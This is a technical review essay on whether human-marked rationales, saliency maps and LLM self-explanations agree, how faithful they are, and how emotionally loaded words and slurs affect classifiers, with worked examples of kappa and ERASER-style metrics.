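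This makes the result hard to interpret as disagreement about evidence. A fragment may come from the paragraph a lawyer would choose and still be useless on its own. The study shows convincingly that these highlights would not help a lawyer, but it gives less evidence about whether the classifier relied on the wrong facts. It also rests on one expert's judgement of ten cases, all of which ended in a finding of a violation.

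Expert time for just ten cases cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could do the judging. They gave three openly available models the same passages and, in some tests, included examples of the expert's assessments. The highest agreement with the expert was a kappa of 0.40, for Llama 3.1 on whether the passages were sufficient. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the real agreement could be anywhere from almost none to substantial.

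## Do language models that name their own key words match people better?

Language models that name their own key words often match people better, at least on short texts with an obvious label. A large language model can classify a text from instructions alone, and a user can then ask it which words led to its answer. This self-explanation is easier to get than a saliency map, and in some comparisons it has matched human rationales more closely than attribution scores from the same model. It is less certain that the model relied on the words it names.

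### Asking the model

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment of a two-sentence film review, and it answered "negative". When they asked which phrase had most influenced this assessment, it returned the review's second sentence, "Alas, these are only hints."

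An attribution method analyzes the calculation that produced the label, whereas a self-explanation is new text that the model generates as a likely reply to the new question, given the review and its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that because this reply comes from another run of the model, nothing grounds it in the process it is supposed to explain.

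The two runs have much in common, though. Most language models process text from left to right, so they represent the review the same way internally whether or not another question follows it. Traces of how the model reached "negative" may therefore still be available when it picks a phrase, but it doesn't have to use them. A model that had never classified the review, and was only given it with the label "negative", could pick the same phrase.

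A user can also ask for the explanation before the label, in which case the explanation becomes part of the model's input and can change the label. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tried both orders with ChatGPT. They asked it to score the importance of words in 100 film-review sentences and compared its scores with those from LIME and occlusion. No method was clearly more faithful than the others, and the three often disagreed about which words mattered. Randl and colleagues note that the sample was small and that language models are not designed to produce numerical scores. Later studies, including theirs, have asked for words or phrases instead.

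### Sentiment, forced labour and climate claims

Brandl and Eberle tested Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral on three tasks. Each model first classified a text. If its answer was correct, the researchers asked it for the words that supported the answer and compared those words with human rationales.

| Task | Cohen's kappa between self-explanations and people |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film-review sentences | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
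| Signs of forced labour in news articles | 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the sign |
| Whether evidence supports a claim about the climate | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The climate figures look less poor next to the annotators' agreement with each other, a kappa of 0.36, although Brandl and Eberle averaged the two in different ways. On sentiment, the models agreed with the annotators about as well as one could hope for from other people, who also differ slightly in how they mark words.

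Brandl and Eberle attribute the differences between tasks to text length and task complexity. A film-review sentence has few words to choose from, and one or two usually determine the label. A news article can contain evidence in several places, so two careful readers may choose different passages. Climate claims, like those in FEVER, may have no single decisive word.

Length seems to matter, since scores were low on long articles even though extra unmarked words tend to raise kappa. But length can't explain why kappa varied from 0.12 to 0.48 within the forced-labour articles, which all come from the same corpus. A sign reporters describe in standard phrases is presumably easier to match than one readers have to infer from several facts. Even the low scores may slightly overstate agreement, since the texts a model classified correctly were probably the easier ones.

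Randl and colleagues used smaller models, two sizes of Gemma and one of Llama 3, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models sorted 200 titles of food recalls by type of hazard and labelled 200 excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the recall titles, where experts had marked one or two key words or phrases, both self-explanations and gradient times input correlated with the experts' marks. In the film excerpts, none of the three attribution methods did. Some self-explanations reproduced the human phrase exactly, and others missed it completely. The prompt asked for as many phrases as the annotators had marked, which gave the models some help.

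In contrast, *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, also from 2024, found that attribution methods generally agreed with people more closely than prompted rationales did, especially after fine-tuning. Self-explanations therefore don't always match people better, and the result may depend on whether the model was fine-tuned for the task.

### Formatting tokens

In Brandl and Eberle's study, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient times input often put weight on formatting tokens, source labels and dates. Besides the text to classify, a prompt contains instructions, line breaks, quotation marks and markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and an attribution method can score any of them. People choose only from the words of the text, and so does a model that follows the instruction to name supporting words.

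The attribution methods may therefore do worse partly because they have more tokens to choose from. Suppose a prompt puts a closing quotation mark and a line break after the restaurant review, and an attribution method ranks the line break first, "wonderful" second, the quotation mark third and "waiter" fourth. The reader marked "waiter" and "wonderful", and a researcher keeps the method's top two tokens.

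| Treatment of the two formatting tokens | Tokens that count as the method's choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | line break, "wonderful" | 0.39 |
| Remove them after choosing the top two | "wonderful" | 0.61 |
| Remove them before choosing the top two | "wonderful", "waiter" | 1 |

Removing the formatting first could thus turn a weak match into a perfect one. But if "but" ranked fourth instead of "waiter", kappa would be only 0.36 after the removal. The effect depends on which words come next in the ranking, so removing the formatting could narrow Brandl and Eberle's gap a lot or hardly at all.

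Source labels and dates are different because, if they are part of the text, people could have marked them and chose not to. Removing them because people ignored them would build the human answer into the comparison. The classifier might also have used them, as one did with "Posting" in the newsgroup messages, and then the attribution would have revealed the kind of flaw it is meant to find.

A high score for a line break may not be an error. Randl and colleagues observe that attention and gradient methods often favour punctuation, which matters for processing language even when it has little to do with the task. Researchers can leave formatting out when they score agreement, but they should keep it when they test faithfulness, because removing it from the saliency map doesn't remove its effect on the model.

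### Are self-explanations more faithful than attributions?

Brandl and Eberle conclude that they are, but their test favoured the self-explanations. Such tests change a text word by word, starting with the most important, and track the effect on the model's output. A self-explanation is an unranked set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words greedily, choosing at each step the word with the largest measured effect on the model. They ordered the human rationales the same way but kept the attributions' own order.

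This can make identical choices look different. Suppose a self-explanation and an attribution method both pick "waiter" and "wonderful" from the restaurant review. Removing "wonderful" lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.80 to 0.35, removing "waiter" lowers it to 0.74, and removing both lowers it to, say, 0.30. A greedy order removes "wonderful" first, so the average drop over the two steps is 0.475. If the attribution method ranked "waiter" first, its average drop would be 0.28.

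The greedy order comes from running the model on altered texts, so it adds information that the self-explanation did not contain. It is close to an occlusion ranking of the words the model named. The test can still show that a self-explanation contains influential words, but not that the model ranks words better than an attribution method does. To show that, Brandl and Eberle would have to reorder the attributions' top words greedily too, or ask each model to rank the words it names.

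Requesting rationales only for correct answers also limits the conclusion. When a model is right, it is more likely to have used the evidence people would use, so the obvious words it names are more likely to be the ones it relied on. The test leaves out mistakes, where a reasonable-sounding explanation could hide what went wrong.

Randl and colleagues used a similar test but didn't restrict it to correct answers. Self-explanations did no worse than attributions, but the words people had marked also did well. On film excerpts, the human marks were among the most faithful explanations for the two larger models. The annotators knew nothing about these models, so passing such a test doesn't require knowledge of how the model works. Randl and colleagues infer that self-explanations are faithful to the extent that they imitate human judgement.

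Models did less well on a narrower test. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Llama 2 for the most important word in each of a set of short texts from a sentiment dataset. Replacing that word with a redaction marker changed 12% of the 7-billion-parameter version's labels, while replacing whichever word had the largest measured effect changed 34%. For the larger version, the figures were 13% and 30%.

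The measured word had an advantage because Doi and colleagues selected it with the same kind of replacement they used in the test. The gap is still large enough to show that the models often failed to name their most influential word. The 34% also shows that the test is strict, since even the most influential word usually couldn't change the label by itself.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether removal tests suit self-explanations. It points out that language models can give different answers to the same input, and that asking for an explanation can affect the prediction. If the label changes after a word is removed, the missing word may therefore have little to do with it. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating each run, using the same prompt throughout, and measuring how often the label changes when no word is removed.

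### Reporting or imitating?

A model's self-explanations could agree closely with people's choices for two reasons. The model may accurately list the words it used, and these may happen to be the words people use. Or it may reproduce what people usually say about such texts, which it learned from its training data. In the restaurant review, the classifier relied on "wonderful" and "but", so an accurate list would contain those two words, whereas an imitation of a typical reader would contain "waiter" and "wonderful". If the classifier had relied on "waiter" and "wonderful", the two lists would be the same.

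Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, favour the second explanation. They extended their earlier work to a third task and to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Self-explanations still largely correlated with human judgement but did not fully follow the model's decision process. The researchers call the words that models name a "guess" based on training data. In their earlier study, the attributions for film excerpts matched neither people nor the self-explanations. This result is consistent with imitation, but poor attributions would also produce it.

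Results from financial data are similar. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables. They also asked each model whether a named feature would have a positive, neutral or negative effect, then compared the answer with the direction of the feature's SHAP values. Even when the prompt asked for a short rationale, average agreement ranged from 29% to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the ordinary meaning of the features' names. However, they asked about each feature in general, so the models were not explaining a decision they had just made.

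Prompts can also make explanations look more human without making them more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change the label they had given it. These edits, called counterfactual self-explanations, are easy to check by classifying the edited text. When the models first had to name the key evidence, more of their edits fell on words that people had marked, but the edits changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues think the prompt pushed the models towards words that look like evidence, whether or not those words had driven the prediction.

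In the same study, larger models did better on both measures. Model size correlated at 0.87 with how often the edits changed the label and at 0.78 with the share of edits that fell on human-marked words. Kalyvas and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. It could also mean that larger models rely more on the same words people do, in which case a model that simply picked the words people would pick would also change the label more often.

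To tell whether a model is reporting what it used or imitating people's answers, researchers need texts on which it relies on something people would not mark. They could fine-tune a model so that a neutral word such as "Tuesday" decides the label, confirm that removing the word changes the label, and then ask the model what mattered. If it named "Tuesday" and a copy without this training did not, that would be evidence of reporting. AlMarri and colleagues suggest a related check for tables, replacing names such as "profit" with neutral codes so that a model can't answer from what the names mean.

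Another approach is to swap explanations between models. If self-explanations only reproduce common knowledge, another model's explanation of the same answer should be just as informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations consistently predicted the model's behavior better, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. This is the best evidence here that self-explanations contain something specific to the model. But the advantage could come from any habit that shows in both a model's explanations and its answers, and the test did not check whether the named words were the influential ones.

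Training experiments suggest that models can learn to name influential words more often. Doi and colleagues fine-tuned their models to name the words with the largest measured effect on the models' labels. On new texts, replacing the named word then changed 30% of the smaller model's labels, up from 12%, and 26% of the larger model's, up from 14%. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead made almost no difference. The models may have learned to use information about their own processing, or just which kinds of words tend to have large effects on their labels.

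*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares how well Llama and Qwen learn to describe Llama's internal features. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own. This suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself, although describing an internal feature is not the same as naming the words that led to a label. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests models on a range of questions about their own behaviour, but leaves open whether good answers come from self-knowledge or ordinary inference.

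## What do emotionally loaded words do to agreement?

Words that carry strong positive or negative feeling, such as "wonderful", "awful" and most insults, can raise or lower agreement between people and classifiers. In a restaurant review, "wonderful" is good evidence that the writer was pleased, so a person and a classifier may both choose it. But people may overestimate how much a classifier relies on such words, and a classifier may rely on "sad" where a person would point to the event that made the writer sad. An overall agreement score doesn't separate these effects.

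### When the feeling is the evidence

Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, compared people with BERT on politeness, sentiment, offensiveness and five emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness. They built a dataset, Hummingbird, from 500 film reviews, tweets and online requests. For each text and style, three crowdworkers decided whether the text had the style and highlighted the words that made them think so. The team fine-tuned BERT on larger datasets for the same styles and used integrated gradients to score each word's importance to the model. They then compared the human and BERT scores across the whole vocabulary instead of text by text.

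| Style | BERT's F1 on the labels | Agreement among people on the words | Correlation between people and BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.87 | 31% | 0.29 |
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 34% | 0.27 |
| Offensiveness | 0.98 | 31% | 0.09 |

Even the correlation for joy is weak, though people did not agree much with each other and scores for rare words are noisy. Counting only frequent words raised the correlation for offensiveness to 0.22. Still, offensive texts are full of loaded words, and BERT's choice of important words in them matched people's poorly even though it labelled the texts almost perfectly.

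The table lists some of the words that scored high with both people and BERT, or with only one of them.

| Style | Both | People only | BERT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | "excited", "love", "entertaining" | "moved", "congrats", "smile" | "movies", "documentary", "baseball" |
| Positive sentiment | "delightful", "lovely", "smart" | "deep", "fun", "best" | "shocking", "scare", "wow" |
| Politeness | "lovely", "delightful", "loving" | "thank", "good", "clear" | "scenes", "hi", "disappointed" |
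| Anger | "awful", "insult", "nasty" | "ignore", "dumb", "rage" | "goat", "exam", "baby" |

Most of the words shared by people and BERT express a feeling or a judgement. Many of the words that only BERT used name a subject people have feelings about, such as baseball or an exam. Hayati and colleagues blame biased training data for these. Such words help predict the label but aren't reasons for it, like "fit" in reviews of car products. But BERT also scored some loaded words highly where people did not. It counted "shocking" and "scare" towards positive sentiment, perhaps because film reviewers can use them as praise.

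Whether people and BERT agree on a loaded word also depends on the label. An outdated racial term was among the top words for both when the label was offensiveness, but only BERT gave it a high score for anger.

Hayati and colleagues also tested whether the chosen words were good evidence of a text's style. They labelled a text as joyful, for example, if it contained at least one word from a list of top joy words. For most styles, lists based on people's highlights worked better than lists based on BERT's scores, although people had marked only 500 texts and BERT was trained on thousands. BERT's lists did better for impoliteness, negative sentiment and fear. People had marked many swear words as impolite or negative, but these words are rare in the older politeness and film-review data. For fear, BERT's list benefited from words such as "facebook" and "theatre" that happened to occur in the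 test texts and may not help with other texts.

The attribution method affects how much of this shared preference is visible. Kancharla's comparison showed that integrated gradients can identify sentiment words that attention rollout misses.

### When people overrate emotional words

People can also overestimate how much a model relied on emotional words. Schuff and colleagues showed people randomly coloured words and collected 7,500 ratings of how important a word was to the model. Strongly positive and strongly negative words received higher ratings than the colours alone would explain, while slightly positive words received the lowest.

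Emotionally loaded words had a small effect on the ratings. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separated the influence of colour from that of sentiment, word length and other factors. The F statistic, which reflects how strong the evidence for each influence is, was 1.6 for sentiment, 4.2 for word length and 729 for colour. Colour also changed the ratings far more than any other factor. So people mostly read the map as intended, but were drawn slightly towards emotional words.

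They ran two more studies, and only the original one clearly showed the effect of sentiment with an ordinary coloured map.

| Study | People | Importance scores | Effect of strong sentiment | Effect of word length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews, sentiment | 50 | random | yes (p = 0.0065) | yes |
| German sentences, fact-checking | 25 | random | not tested | yes |
| English reviews, sentiment | 60 | integrated gradients | not significant (p = 0.063) | yes |

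The last study does not rule the effect out. Each person saw only 50 of its 150 sentences with the ordinary map, which gives 3,000 ratings instead of 7,500. Integrated gradients also tend to score sentiment words highly, which makes the effects of sentiment and colour harder to separate. The same participants saw other sentences with bar charts and with colours adjusted to correct for expected biases. Sentiment narrowly missed significance with the bars (p = 0.051) but had a clear effect with the adjusted colours (p = 0.002). A small bias towards emotional words therefore seems likely, though the evidence for it is much weaker than for word length.

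In the original study, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, ratings levelled off at around 15 letters. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it look more important. Bar charts gave every word the same space and removed the effect of length, but didn't noticeably weaken the effect of sentiment. This fits Schuff and colleagues' view that length affects what people see, while sentiment affects what they expect. Some participants showed such expectations in their comments. One gave a full stop a 3 despite its red colour because they were not sure why it would matter.

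Neighbouring words can change a rating too. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) describes a follow-up in which 100 participants rated words in Wikipedia sentences for a fact-checking model. When the colours were random, a word on the left that belonged to the same phrase, like "New" in "New York", pulled the rating of the next word towards its own importance. Unrelated neighbours pushed ratings the other way. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour instead, so it is not settled which side matters. The follow-up reproduced the effect of word length but did not report one for sentiment. In a phrase such as "incredibly bland", a high rating for "incredibly" might come from its length, its meaning or the colour of "bland".

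All of these participants could see a map. People guessing without one must rely mostly on their own reading, so emotional words could mislead them more, but these studies did not test that. The bias would not always lower agreement. A person who overrates emotional words would be right by luck if the classifier relied on "wonderful", though they might choose "cold" if it relied on "but".

### When the classifier reads the word and people read the situation

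A classifier can label the sentence "I was sad because my brother had left" negative from the word "sad" alone, while a person might say that the feeling comes from the brother's departure.

In *Can Emotion Carriers Explain Automatic Sentiment Prediction?*, Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in 481 personal stories by 45 Italian speakers who were receiving cognitive behavioural therapy. They split the stories into 4,273 short units and divided these among three annotators, so most units were judged by only one person. The annotators rated each unit's sentiment and, if it was positive or negative, chose the people, objects, places or actions that conveyed the writer's feeling. The team then trained an Italian version of BERT, which predicted the sentiment with an F1 of 0.76, and used integrated gradients to score the words in each unit.

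The researchers removed words in order of score, highest first, until the classifier's prediction changed, and counted the removed words as influential. Only 39% of these words were in passages that the annotators had chosen. A sentiment dictionary listed about 40% of the influential nouns, verbs and adjectives as positive or negative, compared with under 5% of those in the chosen passages.

However, the annotators chose from a prepared list of noun and verb phrases, and the researchers had removed words such as "happy" and "sad" from it because these state the sentiment directly. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that people focus on events and their participants, but the study can't show this, because nobody could choose "sad" over "my brother had left". Hummingbird's crowdworkers could choose any word, and they often chose emotional ones.

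The evidence about the classifier is stronger because it doesn't depend on the annotators' options. Masking the emotion words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.36 on average, while masking the highest-scoring passage that people had chosen lowered it by 0.15. This comparison slightly favours emotion words if a unit had several of them, since the researchers masked only one passage. But masking the main word of every chosen passage lowered confidence by a similar amount, 0.14. The classifier relied heavily on emotion words, although about 60% of its influential nouns, verbs and adjectives were neutral according to the dictionary.

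Texts without emotion words are a harder test. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) presents 192 short scenes that convey an emotion through the situation alone, each with a neutral counterpart. In one, a father finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown and the brother has co-signed the account.

An existing emotion classifier gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.24 for the neutral ones. It identified the right emotion for only 5% of the emotional scenes, which is worse than guessing, because it labelled most kinds of scene as disgust. On texts with emotion words, it was right 83% of the time. Those texts came from another collection, so the scenes' lack of emotion words may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the classifier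 depended on such words to tell emotions apart.

Newer language models seem to depend less on emotionally loaded words. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested six models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters on a smaller set of scenes without emotion words. Simple classifiers, called probes, trained on the models' internal activity separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly. Their AUC for identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words, and the drop was smaller for the larger models.

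Probes show that a model's internal activity contains some information, but not that the model uses it to choose a label. Removing emotion words also leaves in the words that usually appear with them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes this objection to a similar study, in which stories conveyed emotions without naming them. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left. Averaging fixed representations of the individual words, ignoring their order, reproduced much of the evidence that the models had understood the emotion. Keeman's neutral scenes reduce this problem because they keep the same characters and setting. But "zero balance" and "withdrawal" still differ from "grown" and "deposits", so a model could partly rely on those words instead of the betrayal.

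### Slurs and identity terms

Slurs are among the most loaded words, but their meaning depends on who uses them and how. Some members of targeted groups have reclaimed slurs as signs of pride or friendship. When a post uses a slur this way, a reader and a classifier may both give that word the most weight and still disagree on the label, because the reader sees affection where the classifier labels the post abusive. An agreement score based only on which words they chose would still be perfect.

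Models often fail to distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 posts, each containing a racial, homophobic or misogynistic slur. They compared the models' verdicts with the majority view of annotators from the targeted groups. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the racial slur it was negative for nearly every system. One moderation system, WildGuard, could not tell the two uses apart. It flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, and nearly every derogatory one too. Its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, so social media posts are not a fair test of its overall quality.

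The annotators often disagreed with each other as well. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected these annotations for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and report alphas of only 0.06 for the racial slur, 0.15 for the homophobic one and 0.21 for the misogynistic one. When people agree so little, even a good model could have a low kappa against their majority vote. People's decisions to report a post had more to do with whether the slur was derogatory and whom it targeted. Readers who don't know a post's author have few clues about either, and interviews suggested that the annotators' own experiences also shaped their readings.

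These comparisons concern labels, so they only suggest that the models relied on the slurs. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) comes closer to measuring that reliance by examining how well the particular slur in a post predicts a model's harm score. The slur predicted the score less well when the models received more context, which suggests that they had relied on it partly for lack of other information. Even so, when a post's author belonged to the targeted group, gender-queer annotators judged at most 40% of the posts flagged by each of the five models to be harmful.

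*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gives more direct evidence from language models' judgments of sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. A threat to murder "that trans person" counted as hateful, while the same threat against a woman counted as exaggerated frustration with an individual. The standard stated in the models' explanations also changed with the group. For women, in some explanations, hostility counted as hate speech only if it included slurs, dehumanising language or calls for violence.

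However, hate speech classifiers do not always give the loaded word the most weight. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* describes a post in which *HateXplain* annotators considered "hate" and "all" decisive, but an ordinary BERT classifier gave its highest attention weights to "you", "go" and "back". This is only one example, and attention weights may not show which words a classifier uses. Still, "go back" can be hostile without containing an insult, so those weights may be less arbitrary than they look.

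### Rating a word's emotion is not the same as relying on it

Language models often rate the emotional content of words much as people do. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave several models rating tasks that people had done in earlier studies. On a standard list of English words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is), 0.79 for arousal (how calming or exciting it is), and 0.89 to 0.93 for individual emotions such as happiness and fear. The list dates from 1999, so the model may have seen the human ratings during training. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which uses another set of ratings, also finds that models match people better on valence and arousal than on some other properties of words.

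Models and people may agree less on the most sensitive words. *Emotional Lexicons* (Iaroshenko and Loukachevitch, 2026) compares models' ratings of Russian words with those of native speakers and experts. The ratings differed more for emotional or sensitive words with strong connotations, the words that matter most in hate speech.

Models also represent some of this information internally without being asked for a rating. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compares internal representations of 44,728 English words with human ratings and finds a correlation of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The correlation for arousal may be lower because arousal depends more on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't provide.

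None of this shows which words a model uses when it labels a text. A model could rate "terrible" as very unpleasant and rightly ignore it when sorting messages into banking and travel. It could also rate every word correctly and still mislabel the text. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), no model without examples to learn from exceeded an accuracy of 0.4 in identifying the emotions that writers had themselves disclosed.

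### What a direct test would look like

No published study seems to have tested whether a word's valence or arousal predicts how closely people and a classifier agree on its importance. *Learning Neural Word Salience Scores* (2017) comes closest. It gives each word a general importance score and compares the scores with human ratings of 13,915 words. The scores were unrelated to valence and arousal but moderately related to how concrete a word was.

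That result is weak evidence about emotional words in classification, because each word had one general score rather than one for a particular decision. A simple correlation with valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, can also miss the effect. If "awful" and "wonderful" are both important and "table" is not, the correlation can be close to zero. Schuff and colleagues' ratings had this pattern, with higher importance at both ends of the scale. A test should therefore use a word's distance from neutral valence.

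A study of this question would need emotional and neutral words that match in frequency, length and position. For example, one message could say "The hotel sent a terrible letter" and another "The hotel sent a separate letter". The adjectives have the same length and position, and a researcher could check that they are about equally common. Both messages would go through a sentiment classifier and a classifier that sorts messages into travel and banking. "Terrible" is evidence of sentiment but not of topic. One group of people would mark the words that justify each label, and another group would guess which words the classifier used.

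For each word $i$, the researcher could then calculate the gap between its importance to people, $h_i$, and its measured importance to the classifier, $m_i$, with both expressed as ranks within the text. A regression would show whether the gap changes with emotional strength:

$$h_i - m_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,|v_i - v_0| + \beta_2\,a_i + \text{controls}$$

Here $v_i$ is the word's valence, $v_0$ is neutral valence and $a_i$ is arousal. A positive $\beta_1$ means people give emotional words more importance than the classifier does, and a negative one means they give them less. The controls would include the importance of neighbouring words. Running the regression separately for each task, and for marks and guesses, would help distinguish the possible explanations.

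| Explanation | Sentiment task | Travel or banking task |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion is real evidence | People and the classifier both favour "terrible" | Neither favours it |
| People overrate emotional words | People's guesses favour it more than the classifier does | People's guesses favour it, but the classifier does not |
| The classifier leans on emotional words | The classifier favours it more than people's marks do | The classifier favours it, but people's marks do not |

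To test whether the classifier ignores the situation, the study would also need texts like Keeman's, in which events convey the feeling. Each scene could appear with and without an added emotion word. If people gave both versions the same label but the classifier gave that label only when the word was present, the classifier would have relied on the word, while people could infer the feeling from the situation.

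The first version of the study could use classifiers that add up a fixed weight for each word, as Qu and colleagues did with product reviews. The researcher would then know how much "terrible" counted toward the classifier's decision, so a poor attribution method could not be the cause of any disagreement between people and the classifier.

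## Does high agreement show that an explanation is correct?

High agreement doesn't show that an explanation is correct. A correct explanation has to identify the words that affected the classifier's output, and the words people mark only show how people would justify the label. Agreement can be evidence under some conditions, but tests that alter the text or the classifier usually provide better evidence.

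Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to judge plausibility and faithfulness separately, partly because an explanation should be as accurate for a wrong prediction as for a right one. Suppose a classifier labels "The food was cold but the waiter was wonderful" negative because of "cold", while a reader would pick "waiter" and "wonderful" as the important words. A saliency map that highlighted those two words would match the reader's choice completely but hide the cause of the mistake.

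They also argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right predictions and reject more of the wrong ones. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model made its decisions. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

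Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies the model and there is always an input on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that a check must be able to show that an explanation is wrong. A low agreement score can't show this, because a correct explanation may also score low.

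### Four possible cases

A saliency map may match people's marks or differ from them, whether or not the classifier uses the words that people use. The restaurant review can illustrate all four combinations.

| Words the classifier used | Words the map highlights | Agreement with the reader | Is the map correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "waiter", "wonderful" | "waiter", "wonderful" | complete | yes |
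| "waiter", "wonderful" | "wonderful", "but" | partial | no |
| "wonderful", "but" | "waiter", "wonderful" | complete | no |
| "wonderful", "but" | "wonderful", "but" | partial | yes |

High agreement doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a researcher who measures agreement doesn't know which words the classifier used. If people and the explanation both pick "waiter", the classifier may have used "waiter", or it may have used "but" and the explanation is wrong. Partial agreement can also come from either a correct or an incorrect explanation.

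Low agreement is the correct result when a classifier relies on something people would ignore. A faithful map of the newsgroup classifier, for example, has to highlight "Posting". A researcher who chose the attribution method that agreed best with people might pick one that highlighted religious words and hid the flaw. But low agreement doesn't show that a map is faithful. A map that highlighted "the" and "food" in the restaurant review would match neither the reader nor the classifier.

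### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement supports an explanation if correct explanations match people's choices of words more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for tasks in which few cues work across varied texts, because a classifier that is accurate on those texts must use these cues, and people probably do too. For example, only "wonderful" strongly indicates the sentiment of "What a wonderful film", so an explanation that highlights it is likely to be correct.

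The chance that a map matching human marks is correct depends on how often correct and incorrect maps match those marks. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all maps are correct. If $a$ is the share of correct maps that match and $b$ is the share of incorrect maps that match, the chance that a matching map is correct is $a/(a+b)$.

| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | Chance that a matching map is correct |
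|---|---|---|---|
| Few valid cues | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Few valid cues, but the explanations imitate people | 0.80 | 0.70 | 53% |
| The classifier often uses accidental cues, and the explanations imitate people | 0.20 | 0.70 | 22% |

If an explanation imitates people, as a language model's explanation of its own answer may, its agreement with people is almost no evidence about whether it is correct. If the classifier also tends to use cues that only happen to correlate with the label, agreement is evidence against the explanation.

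Treating agreement as evidence therefore requires several conditions:

- The classifier is accurate on texts from different sources, so it is unlikely to depend on an accident of one collection.
- The task has few valid cues. A long review may contain a dozen, and an accurate classifier can use different ones from the reader.
- The attribution method doesn't favour the words people choose regardless of the classifier. Researchers can check this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it explains nothing about the network.
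- Neither the classifier nor the explanation method learned from human rationales, since training for agreement can produce a match by itself.

How strongly agreement supports an explanation also depends on where the labels come from. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, distinguish between models that emulate people and models that discover patterns. A model that recognises objects in photographs emulates people, because people's judgements provide the correct answers. A model that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime on bail learns from what defendants did, and may find patterns that people have missed. These are two ends of a scale, and agreement is better evidence towards the emulating end.

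### Removing the marked words, or keeping only them

Researchers often test faithfulness by removing words, as the measures in *ERASER* do. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the marked words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the marked words are kept. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the label that the classifier chose and $r$ is the set of marked words, then

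$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it identifies changes the classifier's output substantially. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone produce nearly the same output. Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better.

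The classifier gave the restaurant review a 0.80 probability of being positive. Suppose it gives the altered texts the following probabilities.

| Marked words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful", "but" | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| "waiter", "wonderful" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| "food", "cold" | 0.91 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

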